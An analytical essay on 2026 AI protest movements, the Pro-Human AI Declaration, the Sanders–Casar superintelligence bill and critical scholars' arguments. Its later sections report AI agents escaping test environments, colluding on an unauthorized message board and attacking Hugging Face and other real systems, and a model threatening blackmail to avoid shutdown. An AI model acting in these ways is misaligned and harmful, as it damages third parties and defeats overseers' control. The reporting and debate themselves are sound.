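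Fournes's summary therefore fits the speakers from PauseAI better than the crowd. Slowing development would help the illustrators only a little, and the musician's license scheme would not limit training at all. Pull the Plug itself demanded legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence and decide how AI should develop. An assembly might choose a pause, strict rules for image generators or neither. This demand comes closer than the 2023 pause letter did to giving the people AI affects a say, as Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors had asked. But a random sample of the public would include few migrants facing automated border controls or workers who filter chatbots' training data. Transformer also noted that climate and economic movements had often called for such assemblies and rarely got far.

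Lurken saw "good points on both sides" of the argument between safety and ethics and thought campaigners could discuss present harms and less likely catastrophes together. Transformer is sympathetic to this kind of coalition and has a stake in the field, since the Future of Life Institute helps fund its publisher, but its reporter recorded both agreement and disagreement among the marchers.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

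On 4 March, days after the London march, the Future of Life Institute released a declaration that it had prepared with a much wider range of allies than it had consulted in 2023. Max Tegmark had invited about 90 people to New Orleans in January to finish it. According to AIChief's *AI's Political Resistance Rises* (2026), a rewrite of a report in The Verge, they included church leaders, union representatives, supporters of Bernie Sanders and commentators loyal to Donald Trump, and they learned who else was coming only when they entered the room. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped with the drafting but could not attend.

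The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, said companies dominate such discussions through their size and money. In 2017, by contrast, the institute had drawn up an earlier set of principles with AI researchers and company leaders, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had endorsed them. In New Orleans, 94% of those present approved even the least popular position.

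The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 clauses under five headings. Fourteen are mainly prohibitions, and the other 19 set rules, rights or goals.

| Heading | What the clauses would prohibit | What they would regulate or require |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | Superintelligence, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable and strong public support; systems able to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction | Off switches; review before development and independent oversight of highly autonomous systems; honest claims about capabilities; human choice over what to delegate; human power to understand and override AI |
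| Avoiding concentration of power | AI monopolies; bailouts and exemptions from oversight; development that closes off humanity's options | Shared prosperity; AI that solves real problems; democratic support for major changes to work and civic life |
| Protecting the human experience | Exploiting children's emotional attachment; stunting children's development; addictive design; AI that poses as a person or a professional, or claims experiences it lacks | Tests of chatbots for harm to mental health before release; labels on content that people could mistake for human work; protection for family, friendship and faith |
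| Human agency and liberty | Legal personhood for AI, and systems designed so that they would deserve it; limits on speech, religion or association; exploiting data about users' mental states | Rights to see, correct and delete personal data, including in training sets; transparent and accountable systems; designs that strengthen their users' abilities |
| Responsibility of AI companies | Use of AI as a shield against liability; undue company influence over the rules | Liability for developers and deployers; criminal penalties for some executives; independent safety standards; ways to trace why AI caused harm; professional duties for AI used in health, finance, law and therapy |

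Most of the prohibitions concern how companies behave or what their products do to users. Three would ban building certain kinds of systems, whatever their use: superintelligence, systems with the listed dangerous abilities, and systems that would deserve personhood. The superintelligence clause repeats the institute's October 2025 statement almost word for word. None of the clauses would impose a pause, so a company could train a model larger than any on the market as long as it fell short of superintelligence and lacked the forbidden abilities.

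The clauses are statements of principle, and some would need much work before anyone could enforce them. One calls for criminal penalties over "prohibited child-targeted systems", but no clause defines these systems. Endorsers agreed only to "the spirit" of the principles. One endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, added a note that the liability provisions would need elaboration.

Several clauses address complaints that critical computing scholars had made about the 2023 letter. The letter had asked for liability for "AI-caused harm", while the declaration calls for holding developers and deployers liable without letting them blame the machine. The clause on honest claims about capabilities would restrain AI hype, and testing chatbots as regulators test drugs resembles the product safety law that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had preferred to a moratorium. The preamble condemns an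 "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, although Gebru and her co-authors had accused the institute of sharing that goal, which is central to what she and Émile Torres later called TESCREAL.

Like the letter, the declaration leaves out discrimination, data workers, energy use and artists' claims over their work. Its preamble laments that machines are replacing human "creators", and its clause on data covers personal information in training sets, but no clause gives illustrators a right to refuse the use of their published work in training or to be paid for it.

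The campaign group Ekō filled some of these gaps when it turned the text into a public petition. In *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), Ekō named Musk and Altman in the first sentence, described AI as built on "our collective human knowledge and creativity", and complained of spying, propaganda and rising energy bills. It evidently expected that naming billionaires and present harms would win more signatures than the institute's own wording.

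### Who endorsed it

By early December the campaign's website listed about 300 organizations, some of them twice, under *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Many are tiny, and the individual endorsers include a bus driver and a seventh grader. The larger groups cover most of the alliances that pause advocates had sought since 2023:

- **Unions:** the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA.
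- **Artists:** SAG-AFTRA again, and the Professional Audiobook Narrators Association. The actors Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Frances Fisher signed as individuals.
- **Religious groups:** the Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, Faith Matters, the Buddhism & AI Initiative and the Sisters of the Earth Community.
- **Pause groups and their allies:** PauseAI, PauseAI Spain, ControlAI, Evitable and the institute itself.

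SAG-AFTRA's endorsement matters more than any single actor's. In October 2025, individual celebrities signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. In 2026, the performers' union endorsed a text containing the same prohibition, along with many clauses unrelated to extinction.

No leading critical computing institute endorsed the declaration. The signatories do not include DAIR, the AI Now Institute, Data & Society or the Algorithmic Justice League, nor Bender, Gebru, Margaret Mitchell, Ruha Benjamin, Narayanan, Kapoor or Torres. The closest link is Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and signed as president of the Signal Foundation. Duana Fullwiley, a Stanford anthropologist who has written about race and genetics, also signed. The New Orleans guest list is private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the institute invited the others, and a missing signature does not prove that anyone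 refused.

The coalition's conservative members may have made it harder for some critical computing scholars to join. The institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), prominently featured Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. It also quoted Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, who accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" against the family. Critical computing scholars also object to transhumanism, but mostly because of its roots in eugenics.

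Tegmark had also shifted his emphasis since 2023, from extinction toward work. In Dawn's report on the declaration, *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, he warned that superintelligence could by definition "replace every human job". In a poll of 1,004 likely voters that the institute commissioned and reported in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until it was proven safe and had public support, and 9% disagreed. Agreeing with a principle in a survey takes little commitment, though, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people would accept slower growth or march for a ban.

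### The September warnings

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who led alignment work at Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Two other safety researchers at the company supported Coxon's account. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people viewed Coxon's post more than 100 million times within days.

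Insiders had given similar warnings before. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a testing environment. The employees included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

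Lichtenberg offered two explanations for Coxon's much larger audience. One was an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. The other was that public opinion had changed. Polls had found majorities against new data centers since February and March, and by September 77% of respondents in one survey were worried about higher electricity rates. If the second explanation is right, anger about a present harm made people more willing to listen to a warning about extinction. Concern about one may then have helped the other, contrary to the charge that fear of extinction distracts from present harms. But the only evidence is that the two trends coincided, and Coxon's post might have spread widely anyway.

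Politicians responded within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, who had tried to block state AI laws the year before, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of Parliament proposed banning "out-of-control" models.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

The bill that went furthest, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, originated before Coxon resigned. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September, and the walkout's organizers date a statement by Sanders supporting it to 3 September. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with a list of "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Unlike the New Orleans declaration, it combined a ban on one kind of system with a temporary halt to others.

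The precursor traits are the most contentious part. A law that banned only superintelligence would forbid something that does not yet exist, and a company could break it by accident before anyone noticed. Also banning these earlier warning signs would let regulators step in sooner, but it brings existing products closer to the ban. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), as a priority for the next Congress. The original bill had not become law by early December.

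### The National Walkout to Freeze AI

Irreplaceable, the organization behind the October walkout, also predated Coxon's post. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national unions had launched it in August to voice "anxiety and anger about AI" and to press for federal laws, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). The events of September gave it a call to action and much of its evidence. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quoted Senators Sanders and Chris Murphy and five people who worked or had worked at AI companies: Coxon, Hubinger, Leo Gao of OpenAI, and the chief executives Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. Amodei had written on 12 September that companies must improve their models more slowly.

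Critics such as Bender had treated executives' warnings as advertising for powerful products. Irreplaceable instead used such warnings as an admission. It said that the people building AI think it could kill everyone, then accused companies of already "stealing our work, destroying jobs, wrecking our climate, and surveilling our communities". The organizers promised not to give up their careers, their backyards (probably a reference to data centers), their privacy or their lives "for the sake of AI profit".

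The organizers argued that the same companies were responsible for both job losses and the risk of extinction, and that people who already take others' work for profit cannot be trusted with a technology they admit might kill everyone. This argument did not require them to show that job losses lead to extinction, or that one matters more than the other. Charlie Harrison had recommended much the same approach to pause groups in 2023.

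The organizers' demand was less precise than their accusation. "Freeze AI Now" does not specify which systems should stop, for how long or on what conditions, whereas the Future of Life Institute had used GPT-4 as a threshold in 2023. KQED described the aim as a pause that would give the public and Congress time to set limits. Stopping new development would not remove the surveillance systems and data centers or reverse the layoffs that the organizers complained of, unless Congress dealt with them too.

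The term "freeze" comes from the campaign against nuclear weapons. Irreplaceable recalled that a million people filled Central Park on 12 June 1982, that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink", and that "they walked out in 1982". The rally was on a Saturday, so few people had to walk out of work or school to attend, and the first treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles came five years later. The comparison is still useful to campaigners because the nuclear freeze, like the one they want, would have stopped both sides from building more without first settling what to do about what they had already built.

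Irreplaceable first listed eighteen organizations as partners, including National Nurses United, Food & Water Watch, the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March and Public Citizen. It later added four more, among them the Campus Climate Network. Evitable and Stop the AI Race were the clearest links to the pause movement. The list did not include PauseAI, SAG-AFTRA or any of the religious groups that had endorsed the declaration. The alliance was mostly progressive, whereas the declaration had drawn support from across the political spectrum. Public Citizen and Evitable were part of both.

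KQED reported that activists gathered in 50 cities and on college campuses on 20 October, but gave no national total. About two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco with signs such as "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Stop the AI Race had drawn a crowd of the same size on 17 September to a rally outside the software company Salesforce's annual conference, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). That rally took place nine days after a post that drew more than 100 million views. Online alarm had not yet brought large crowds to these protests in San Francisco, where many of the companies have their offices, although weekday protests are hard for people with jobs and classes to attend.

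Local news outlets took the walkout seriously and mostly repeated its broader concerns. Before the event, Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported the students' demand for a national freeze and more public oversight. NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026) listed jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety as expected topics for the speakers. It did not list extinction, though "public safety" may have implied it. In 2023, by contrast, newspapers had led with the institute's fears and used present harms as the rebuttal.

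### Stop AI

Stop AI did not endorse the declaration and was not listed among the walkout's partners. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024, and it grew out of an informal "No AGI" hashtag. According to PauseAI, the two wanted to break the law in protests and left to start their own group when PauseAI's leaders refused. Stop AI's members soon blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, where police arrested three of them in February 2025. Reichstadter joined a hunger strike outside AI companies that September. PauseAI asks for a temporary halt and keeps its protests legal.

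The quarrel was also about who counted as an ally. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* described Stop AI as extremely hostile to the rest of the AI safety field. One Stop AI protester jumped onstage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker, who chaired the trust that oversees Anthropic, a murderer. Another shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, and the group criticized Eliezer Yudkowsky online, although both men have campaigned against the race to build AGI. Other pause groups share some of this anger. ControlAI has attacked Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has become steadily more critical of the community she came from.

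That hostility helps explain why Stop AI gained an unexpected supporter in Émile Torres, Gebru's co-author on the TESCREAL paper and one of the best-known critics of AI safety and effective altruism. Torres appeared on the first episode of the group's podcast, posted a photograph in one of its T-shirts and for a time displayed the stop sign emoji its supporters use. Torres has long accepted a moratorium that might be permanent. Stop AI wanted no AGI at all and attacked effective altruists in public, so it offered a halt without the philosophy Torres objects to. Torres's support remains the clearest case of someone from the critical side backing a group that also fears extinction, but no critical computing institute followed.

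The association became awkward in November 2025, when OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices over threats from someone linked to Stop AI. The group said a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. It reported the danger to the authorities and the AI companies, and both the group and Torres condemned him. Earlier that year, Torres had warned that people in the AI safety community might start talking about force, and had mostly blamed Yudkowsky's writing. The alleged threat came from someone linked to Stop AI, which despised that community but shared its fear of AGI.

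PauseAI US responded that it had not worked with Stop AI since the group's founding. Transformer reported, however, that PauseAI had organized a protest in 2024 with the man accused of the threats. People from PauseAI also objected to Transformer calling the groups "anti-AI", because they oppose AGI and many of them like technology. Campaigners who want generative AI out of universities or illustration would have less reason to object to the label.

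### Two events in London

PauseAI's British branch grew quickly after Coxon resigned. Two people had attended its first protest, outside Google DeepMind in 2023. Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026) reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up in the days before the branch demonstrated at Downing Street on 15 September 2026. Foot reported a 10% chance of extinction "by the end of the decade", but Hubinger had written "within the next decade", which ends several years later. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiled Laiba Rehman, a volunteer who helped to organize an emergency protest and had put her astrophysics degree on hold because she thought extinction could come within two years. The article also covered job cuts, unlicensed copying of artists' work, traumatized data workers and the electricity used by data centers, combining concerns that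 activists and scholars had spent three years arguing over.

PauseAI held what it called its largest rally yet on 21 November. Mills (2026) reported in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that around 1,000 people demanded a moratorium on advanced AI until companies had verifiable safety protocols and democratic controls were in place. Even if that figure is right, at most about one in twenty of the people who had signed up in September came. The rally was still two or three times the size of the February march, and PauseAI organized it without Pull the Plug, its co-organizer in February.

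Two weeks later, on 5 December, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led the "March Against The Machines" from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Mills counted hundreds of marchers behind giant heads of Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Kumar (2026), in the Telugu report *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం* (roughly, "People take to the streets against AI"), wrote that the protesters feared AI would eliminate jobs and widen inequality, especially for already disadvantaged groups. Duncan McCann, head of technology at the Good Law Project, a legal campaign group, joined the march.

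The invitation read much more like the work of critical computing scholars than of pause advocates. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* listed misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright, strained public services and environmental damage, and stressed the harm to women, racialized people and trans people. It did not mention extinction or superintelligence, and it called for regulation and democratic oversight instead of a pause. The group's sign-up form, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, offered climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs and an "Other" option, but no AI safety bloc. The organizers planned a meeting after the march on the results of what they called the UK's first major citizens' assembly on AI, so part of their February demand had been acted on.

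By the time of the two events, the February partners had moved toward different demands, but there is no record that they had fallen out, and neither publicly blamed the other for holding separate events. Pull the Plug invited "any and all organisations" concerned about AI, which would include PauseAI, and some marchers carried placards that read "Stop AI before it stops us". The two groups' demands for democratic controls also overlapped. A simpler explanation for the separate dates is that the groups no longer needed each other to draw a crowd, as they had in February. PauseAI could now attract more people with extinction as its main message, while Pull the Plug could call on climate activists and unions who cared about other issues.

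## Critical scholars on the 2026 campaigns

While unions, climate groups and religious organizations joined campaigns against superintelligence in 2026, some scholars who had rejected the 2023 letter criticized the politicians who listened to pause advocates. Senator Bernie Sanders disappointed them most, because they admired his long record on labor. In late April, about four months before he backed a ban on superintelligence, Sanders hosted a panel on the "existential threat of AI". In their 4 May podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips from the panel and answered each one.

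Alex Hanna is a sociologist and the director of research at DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute. Nathalie Maréchal, their guest, works on technology policy at Northeastern University and was speaking for herself. The podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, takes its format from a television comedy whose characters heckle bad films. Much of the episode is mockery, but the three also argued against joining forces with pause advocates.

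### Sanders's panel and the union leaders

Sanders told his audience that the world's richest people were building "a runaway train with no brakes", and that governments should already have paused AI development. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute suggested visiting the Washington zoo and asking whether the smartest species was in the cages. David Krueger, an AI researcher, added that people have driven many species extinct while pursuing other projects, and that a much smarter AI would probably do the same to people.

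Hanna replied that the zoo argument assumes intelligence decides who dominates whom, when people may just like caging animals. Bender pointed out that viruses and bacteria can kill people too. That is a fair objection to ranking species by intelligence, but it doesn't make AI safer. If a virus can kill millions without intelligence, an AI system wouldn't need a mind to be dangerous either. Maréchal said Sanders believes AI will become conscious, but in the clips he spoke only of intelligence and control.

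The hosts' main complaint was about priorities. Hanna said Sanders mentioned data centers and labor in passing and then concentrated on extinction. Maréchal compared the panel with a press conference Sanders had held a few weeks earlier with leaders of the nurses', teachers', flight attendants' and auto workers' unions. Maréchal, who attended, thought the union leaders had "really nailed it" and that Sanders had been "really on point" apart from a few phrases about doom. Maréchal argued that the AI industry wants to eliminate labor as an economic and political force, and with it the bargaining power that workers' rights depend on.

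Bender and Hanna's circle had made the same distinction in December 2025. In *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, an article in the podcast's newsletter, Muldowney (2025) criticized a report from Sanders's Senate committee that predicted AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. According to Muldowney, the committee's staff had used ChatGPT for the analysis, quoted Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and McKinsey, and interviewed no workers. Muldowney nevertheless supported the report's proposals for a 32-hour week, profit-sharing, a "robot tax", restored pensions and twice as many union members.

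The criticism of the report's method is sound regardless of what AI can do, because a chatbot's answer is not good evidence of which jobs chatbots can take. But the podcast offers little evidence that fear of extinction had pushed labor off Sanders's agenda. By Maréchal's own account, Sanders had held an impressive event with union leaders only weeks before the panel.

### Allies, money and "Bernie to Bannon"

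Maréchal blamed Sanders's turn on what she called the "enemy of my enemy" fallacy. She said that progressives, who know that technology companies do harm, see effective altruists quarreling with the industry's right wing and conclude that effective altruists must be friends. Too many people in Washington were making this mistake, she said, partly because effective altruists were spending heavily on congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. Bender thought that anyone who traced the funding would see that neither side represented most people on the planet.

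Some of this money is easy to trace. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, reported that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. In 2022 Open Philanthropy's fellowship program placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, later picked Heinrich as one of four senators to lead AI policy work through a series of "Insight Forums".

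Effective altruists had access to lawmakers, but the hosts of the nine forums recalled that only one was entirely about extinction risk. Loi and colleagues gave no figure for spending on present harms, so readers cannot tell how much the money skewed the debate.

Hanna cited SB 1047, the vetoed California safety bill, as a case in which extinction risk had crowded out laws on discrimination, labor, copyright and data transparency. The legislative record doesn't support this for every subject, since Governor Newsom signed laws on training data and digital replicas in the same month that he vetoed the bill. Hanna did not name a bill on discrimination or labor that SB 1047 had displaced.

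The disagreement over allies was sharpest on the panel, when Tegmark celebrated what he jokingly called the "Bernie to Bannon coalition". Maréchal granted that people of all political views would dislike a superintelligence that wiped out humanity, but thought it meant little that they agreed about a danger she considered imaginary. Asked about the most important issues of 2026, she named the technology industry's takeover of the US government, federal troops in American cities, the treatment of immigrants and the war against Iran. Those priorities give her good reason to avoid an alliance with Steve Bannon, who supports the political movement she holds responsible for several of these problems.

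Maréchal also rejected a more modest version of the alliance. Colleagues at progressive nonprofits had told her that they should work with people who fear extinction and teach them to care about racism and poverty, since the same policies would help with both sets of concerns. She replied that this was impossible because extinction risk is "made up". Holly Elmore of PauseAI US had made the same argument as the colleagues, but as a pause advocate.

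Maréchal's reply does not follow. Even if the danger were imaginary, a law that made companies liable for harm would help the people they harm now, and there would be no harm in it also reassuring people who fear that danger. The alliance would instead fail because the partners would stop agreeing on a law once they had to decide what to give up to get it passed, a problem Maréchal also hinted at.

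### The comparison with nuclear treaties

Sanders wanted countries to regulate AI by treaty, as they had regulated nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Maréchal objected that nuclear weapons exist and superintelligence does not, and that arms negotiators know people decide how many bombs to build and when to use them, and do not treat bombs as having a will of their own. She argued that talk of superintelligence attributes agency to an imaginary being and leaves out those who build, sell and profit from AI. Bender added that nuclear treaties are promises between governments about their own conduct, whereas an AI treaty would commit governments to controlling private companies.

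The difference Bender describes is real, but governments have dealt with it before. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to phase out chemicals that private companies were making. Countries can also act before a danger exists. In the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, they agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, which none of them had done.

Maréchal's point about agency is better, and it counts against simply copying the nuclear treaties. Inspectors can count missiles, and a missile stays where its owner put it. Two months after the podcast, OpenAI's agents left the environment in which the company was testing them. The comparison therefore fails partly because AI systems can act in ways that nobody ordered, which is what pause advocates worry about.

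### Gebru on marketing and existing law

Timnit Gebru, who won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026, criticized AI executives in interviews that autumn. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) quotes her saying that Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei market their products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She said they were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that courts would not hold them liable under existing laws. She called the result regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

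Five weeks later Gebru explained the connection between fear and control to the journalist Gil Duran. In the transcript, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she says she has spent her time telling reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist". She recalled asking Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill everyone, but AI could.

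In her view, billionaires who talk this way are sending a coded message that the machine will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and the apocalypse if anyone else does. She saw the Future of Life Institute's letters of 2015 and 2023 as part of this pattern, and thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had stepped up such talk because they wanted defense contracts and were preparing to sell shares to the public.

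The events of September lend her argument considerable support. On 12 September, Amodei and Altman both called for AI development to slow down (NPR, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026). Eleven days later, they briefed the UN Security Council on the risks. On 29 September, 17 days after the calls for a slowdown, Amodei, Musk, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and other executives joined President Trump at the White House and signed voluntary safety standards, according to Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026).

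Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, also saw misdirection in the executives' warnings. He objected that they talked like "passive witnesses" to an inevitable danger that someone else should prevent, although their own companies were creating it. He had just been to a meeting in suburban New Jersey where his neighbors asked their representative in Congress about both data centers and self-improving machines taking over the world. At least in that room, fear of a machine takeover had not replaced concern about data centers.

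Gebru's account is less convincing when applied to everyone who warns of extinction. Altman urged caution in the same announcement that delayed OpenAI's share sale, and Gebru told Duran that the company was using the danger as an excuse. If a warning counts as marketing when a company is about to sell shares and as an excuse when it decides not to, nothing the company does could count against the theory.

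Anthropic did go public on 19 November, in the largest IPO on record (Associated Press, "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever", November 2026). Months of talk about extinction evidently did not scare investors away, though that does not prove the talk attracted them. Salesmanship also does not explain Jacob Coxon, who gave up his job at Anthropic, or the volunteers of PauseAI, who have no product to sell. The "good guys" message fits badly with a demand that nobody build superintelligence.

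Her remedy, enforcing existing liability law, was tested that same month. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on another company, arguing that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards", November 2026). The state had to show only that OpenAI had been careless with a system it controlled, not that the system was superintelligent.

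Liability works best when the harm is limited, someone survives to sue and the company can pay. Loi and colleagues criticized longtermists by pointing out that a superintelligence does not threaten a company's balance sheet, because either it stays under control and profits are safe, or everyone dies and profits no longer matter. For the same reason, the threat of lawsuits cannot deter a company from risking extinction. Anyone who believes that risk is real therefore needs rules that apply before the harm, and cannot rely on Gebru's remedy alone.

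Some of the scholars' allies expected a different disaster. *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble Not the Apocalypse*, published by the LPE Project, a network of law and political economy scholars, faults Sanders for repeating the industry's claim that an AI revolution is near, and warns of an economic catastrophe when the speculative boom ends. Hanna agreed, though the figure she gave on the podcast, that AI investments make up 75% of the world economy, is many times too high. Critics who predict a crash are also making a forecast, so they disagree with pause advocates partly about which future to prepare for.

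### AlgorithmWatch and the arithmetic of extinction

Unlike Bender, Hanna and Gebru, AlgorithmWatch accepts that the most powerful AI could be dangerous in the long run. In September 2025, before most of the events described here, Loi and colleagues wrote that they took long-term risks from highly capable systems seriously and that existing models "already demand urgent governance". They objected to making AGI or superintelligence the sole focus of policy.

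Their first reason was technological determinism, the assumption that technology advances along a fixed path. Politicians who assume AGI is coming ask how to align it with human values, but never whether to have it or who should develop it. Loi and colleagues quoted Altman's statement that OpenAI now knew how to build AGI, and the criticism fits him well. But they also cited, as a pessimistic example, a 2023 essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for shutting AI development down. Yudkowsky cannot have thought AGI inevitable if he was asking governments to prevent it. Pause advocates treat AGI as a policy outcome that people can choose or avoid, just as AlgorithmWatch wants politicians to do.

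The second reason concerned the arithmetic behind longtermism. Suppose that a trillion people could live in the future. A policy that lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand would then save 100 million lives on average, and outrank almost anything a government could do for people alive today. Loi and colleagues objected that these probabilities, unlike the odds of a coin toss, are experts' personal judgments about something that has never happened. They also objected that the method has no place for rights or dignity, which can't be multiplied, so the calculation leaves out a person's right not to suffer discrimination even though no one has argued that it doesn't matter.

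They concluded that work on present and long-term harms could in principle inform each other, but that longtermists' methods are "designed to override" every other concern. Tegmark's 2023 remark about extinction is an example of this tendency, but many pause advocates can make their case without counting future generations. With eight billion people alive, even a 10% chance of extinction, the low end of Evan Hubinger's estimate, comes to 800 million expected deaths. Rejecting longtermism does not change that figure. A critic has to dispute the 10%, and Loi and colleagues' first objection is useful here, because the estimate is a personal judgment by someone who knows the technology well but has no record of similar events to go by.

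Loi and colleagues also described how present harms could lead to catastrophe. Human rights violations weaken democracies, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and without cooperation governments cannot deal with existential threats. They thought this route as plausible as an AI with the wrong goals, but acknowledged that they had no empirical research on how much longtermists neglect it. Instead of a moratorium, they proposed assessing AI systems' effects on fundamental rights, investigating data centers and the conditions of the workers who train AI, and testing chatbots for false information about elections. They were also willing to borrow forecasting methods, as long as quantifying risks did not cause rights to be overlooked.

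### What AI systems did in 2026

The arguments on the May podcast depended much more on what AI can do than AlgorithmWatch's did. Maréchal said superintelligence was "made up", and Bender expected that nobody would ever build it. Superintelligence was still hypothetical in December, but the hosts also dismissed claims about existing systems. When Krueger told Sanders that AI was writing almost all of the leading companies' code and that the companies were trying to automate their research, Hanna called this "bullshit". Bender described AI agents as "synthetic text extruding machines" connected to other software so that they take "random actions".

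Krueger had said that whenever people claimed AI would never do something, it either could already do it or learned to within a year. Maréchal asked for evidence. Hanna answered that the usual evidence came from flawed tests, often created by the companies themselves. On one test of real programming problems, the best model solved 2% in late 2023, and the later Claude Mythos Preview solved 93.9%. Hanna doubted that such scores showed much about work outside the test, and Bender added that the answers might have been in the training data, which the companies keep secret. Gebru made the same complaint about testing on training data a month later in *Timnit Gebru* (Satyanarayana, 2026), which quoted her calling the whole field "corporate-driven and sloppy".

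These are good reasons to distrust a test score, but they do not apply to the two kinds of evidence that appeared in the following months.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR found in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 cooperated on the attack, and their main shared motive seemed to be to find out how the evaluation would score them.

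In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed four more break-ins. Its testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they did.

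These cases are directly relevant to an exchange in the podcast. Tegmark had told Sanders about an experiment in which an AI system that was about to be shut down threatened to expose an executive's affair. Bender said that Anthropic had merely been writing "interactive fiction" with its model. Her description was reasonable, since the company and the affair were invented. But a model connected to real servers can damage them as badly when it treats them as part of a story as when it understands they are real.

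The other evidence came from mathematics. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" (October 2026), together with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof could not have been in the training data because nobody had found one, and it doesn't matter that a company announced it because anyone can run the check. Bender may still be right that such models only reproduce patterns in text, but that no longer limits what they can achieve.

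Writers on the left drew different conclusions from the break-ins. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) compared the reports to cockroaches, since anyone who sees one can expect more. He listed the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and told readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), who has long criticized exaggerated claims about AI, rejected Coxon's suggestion that humanity might be gone within five years and thought such talk had made matters worse. But he defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted part of the warning, especially its account of what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic believe.

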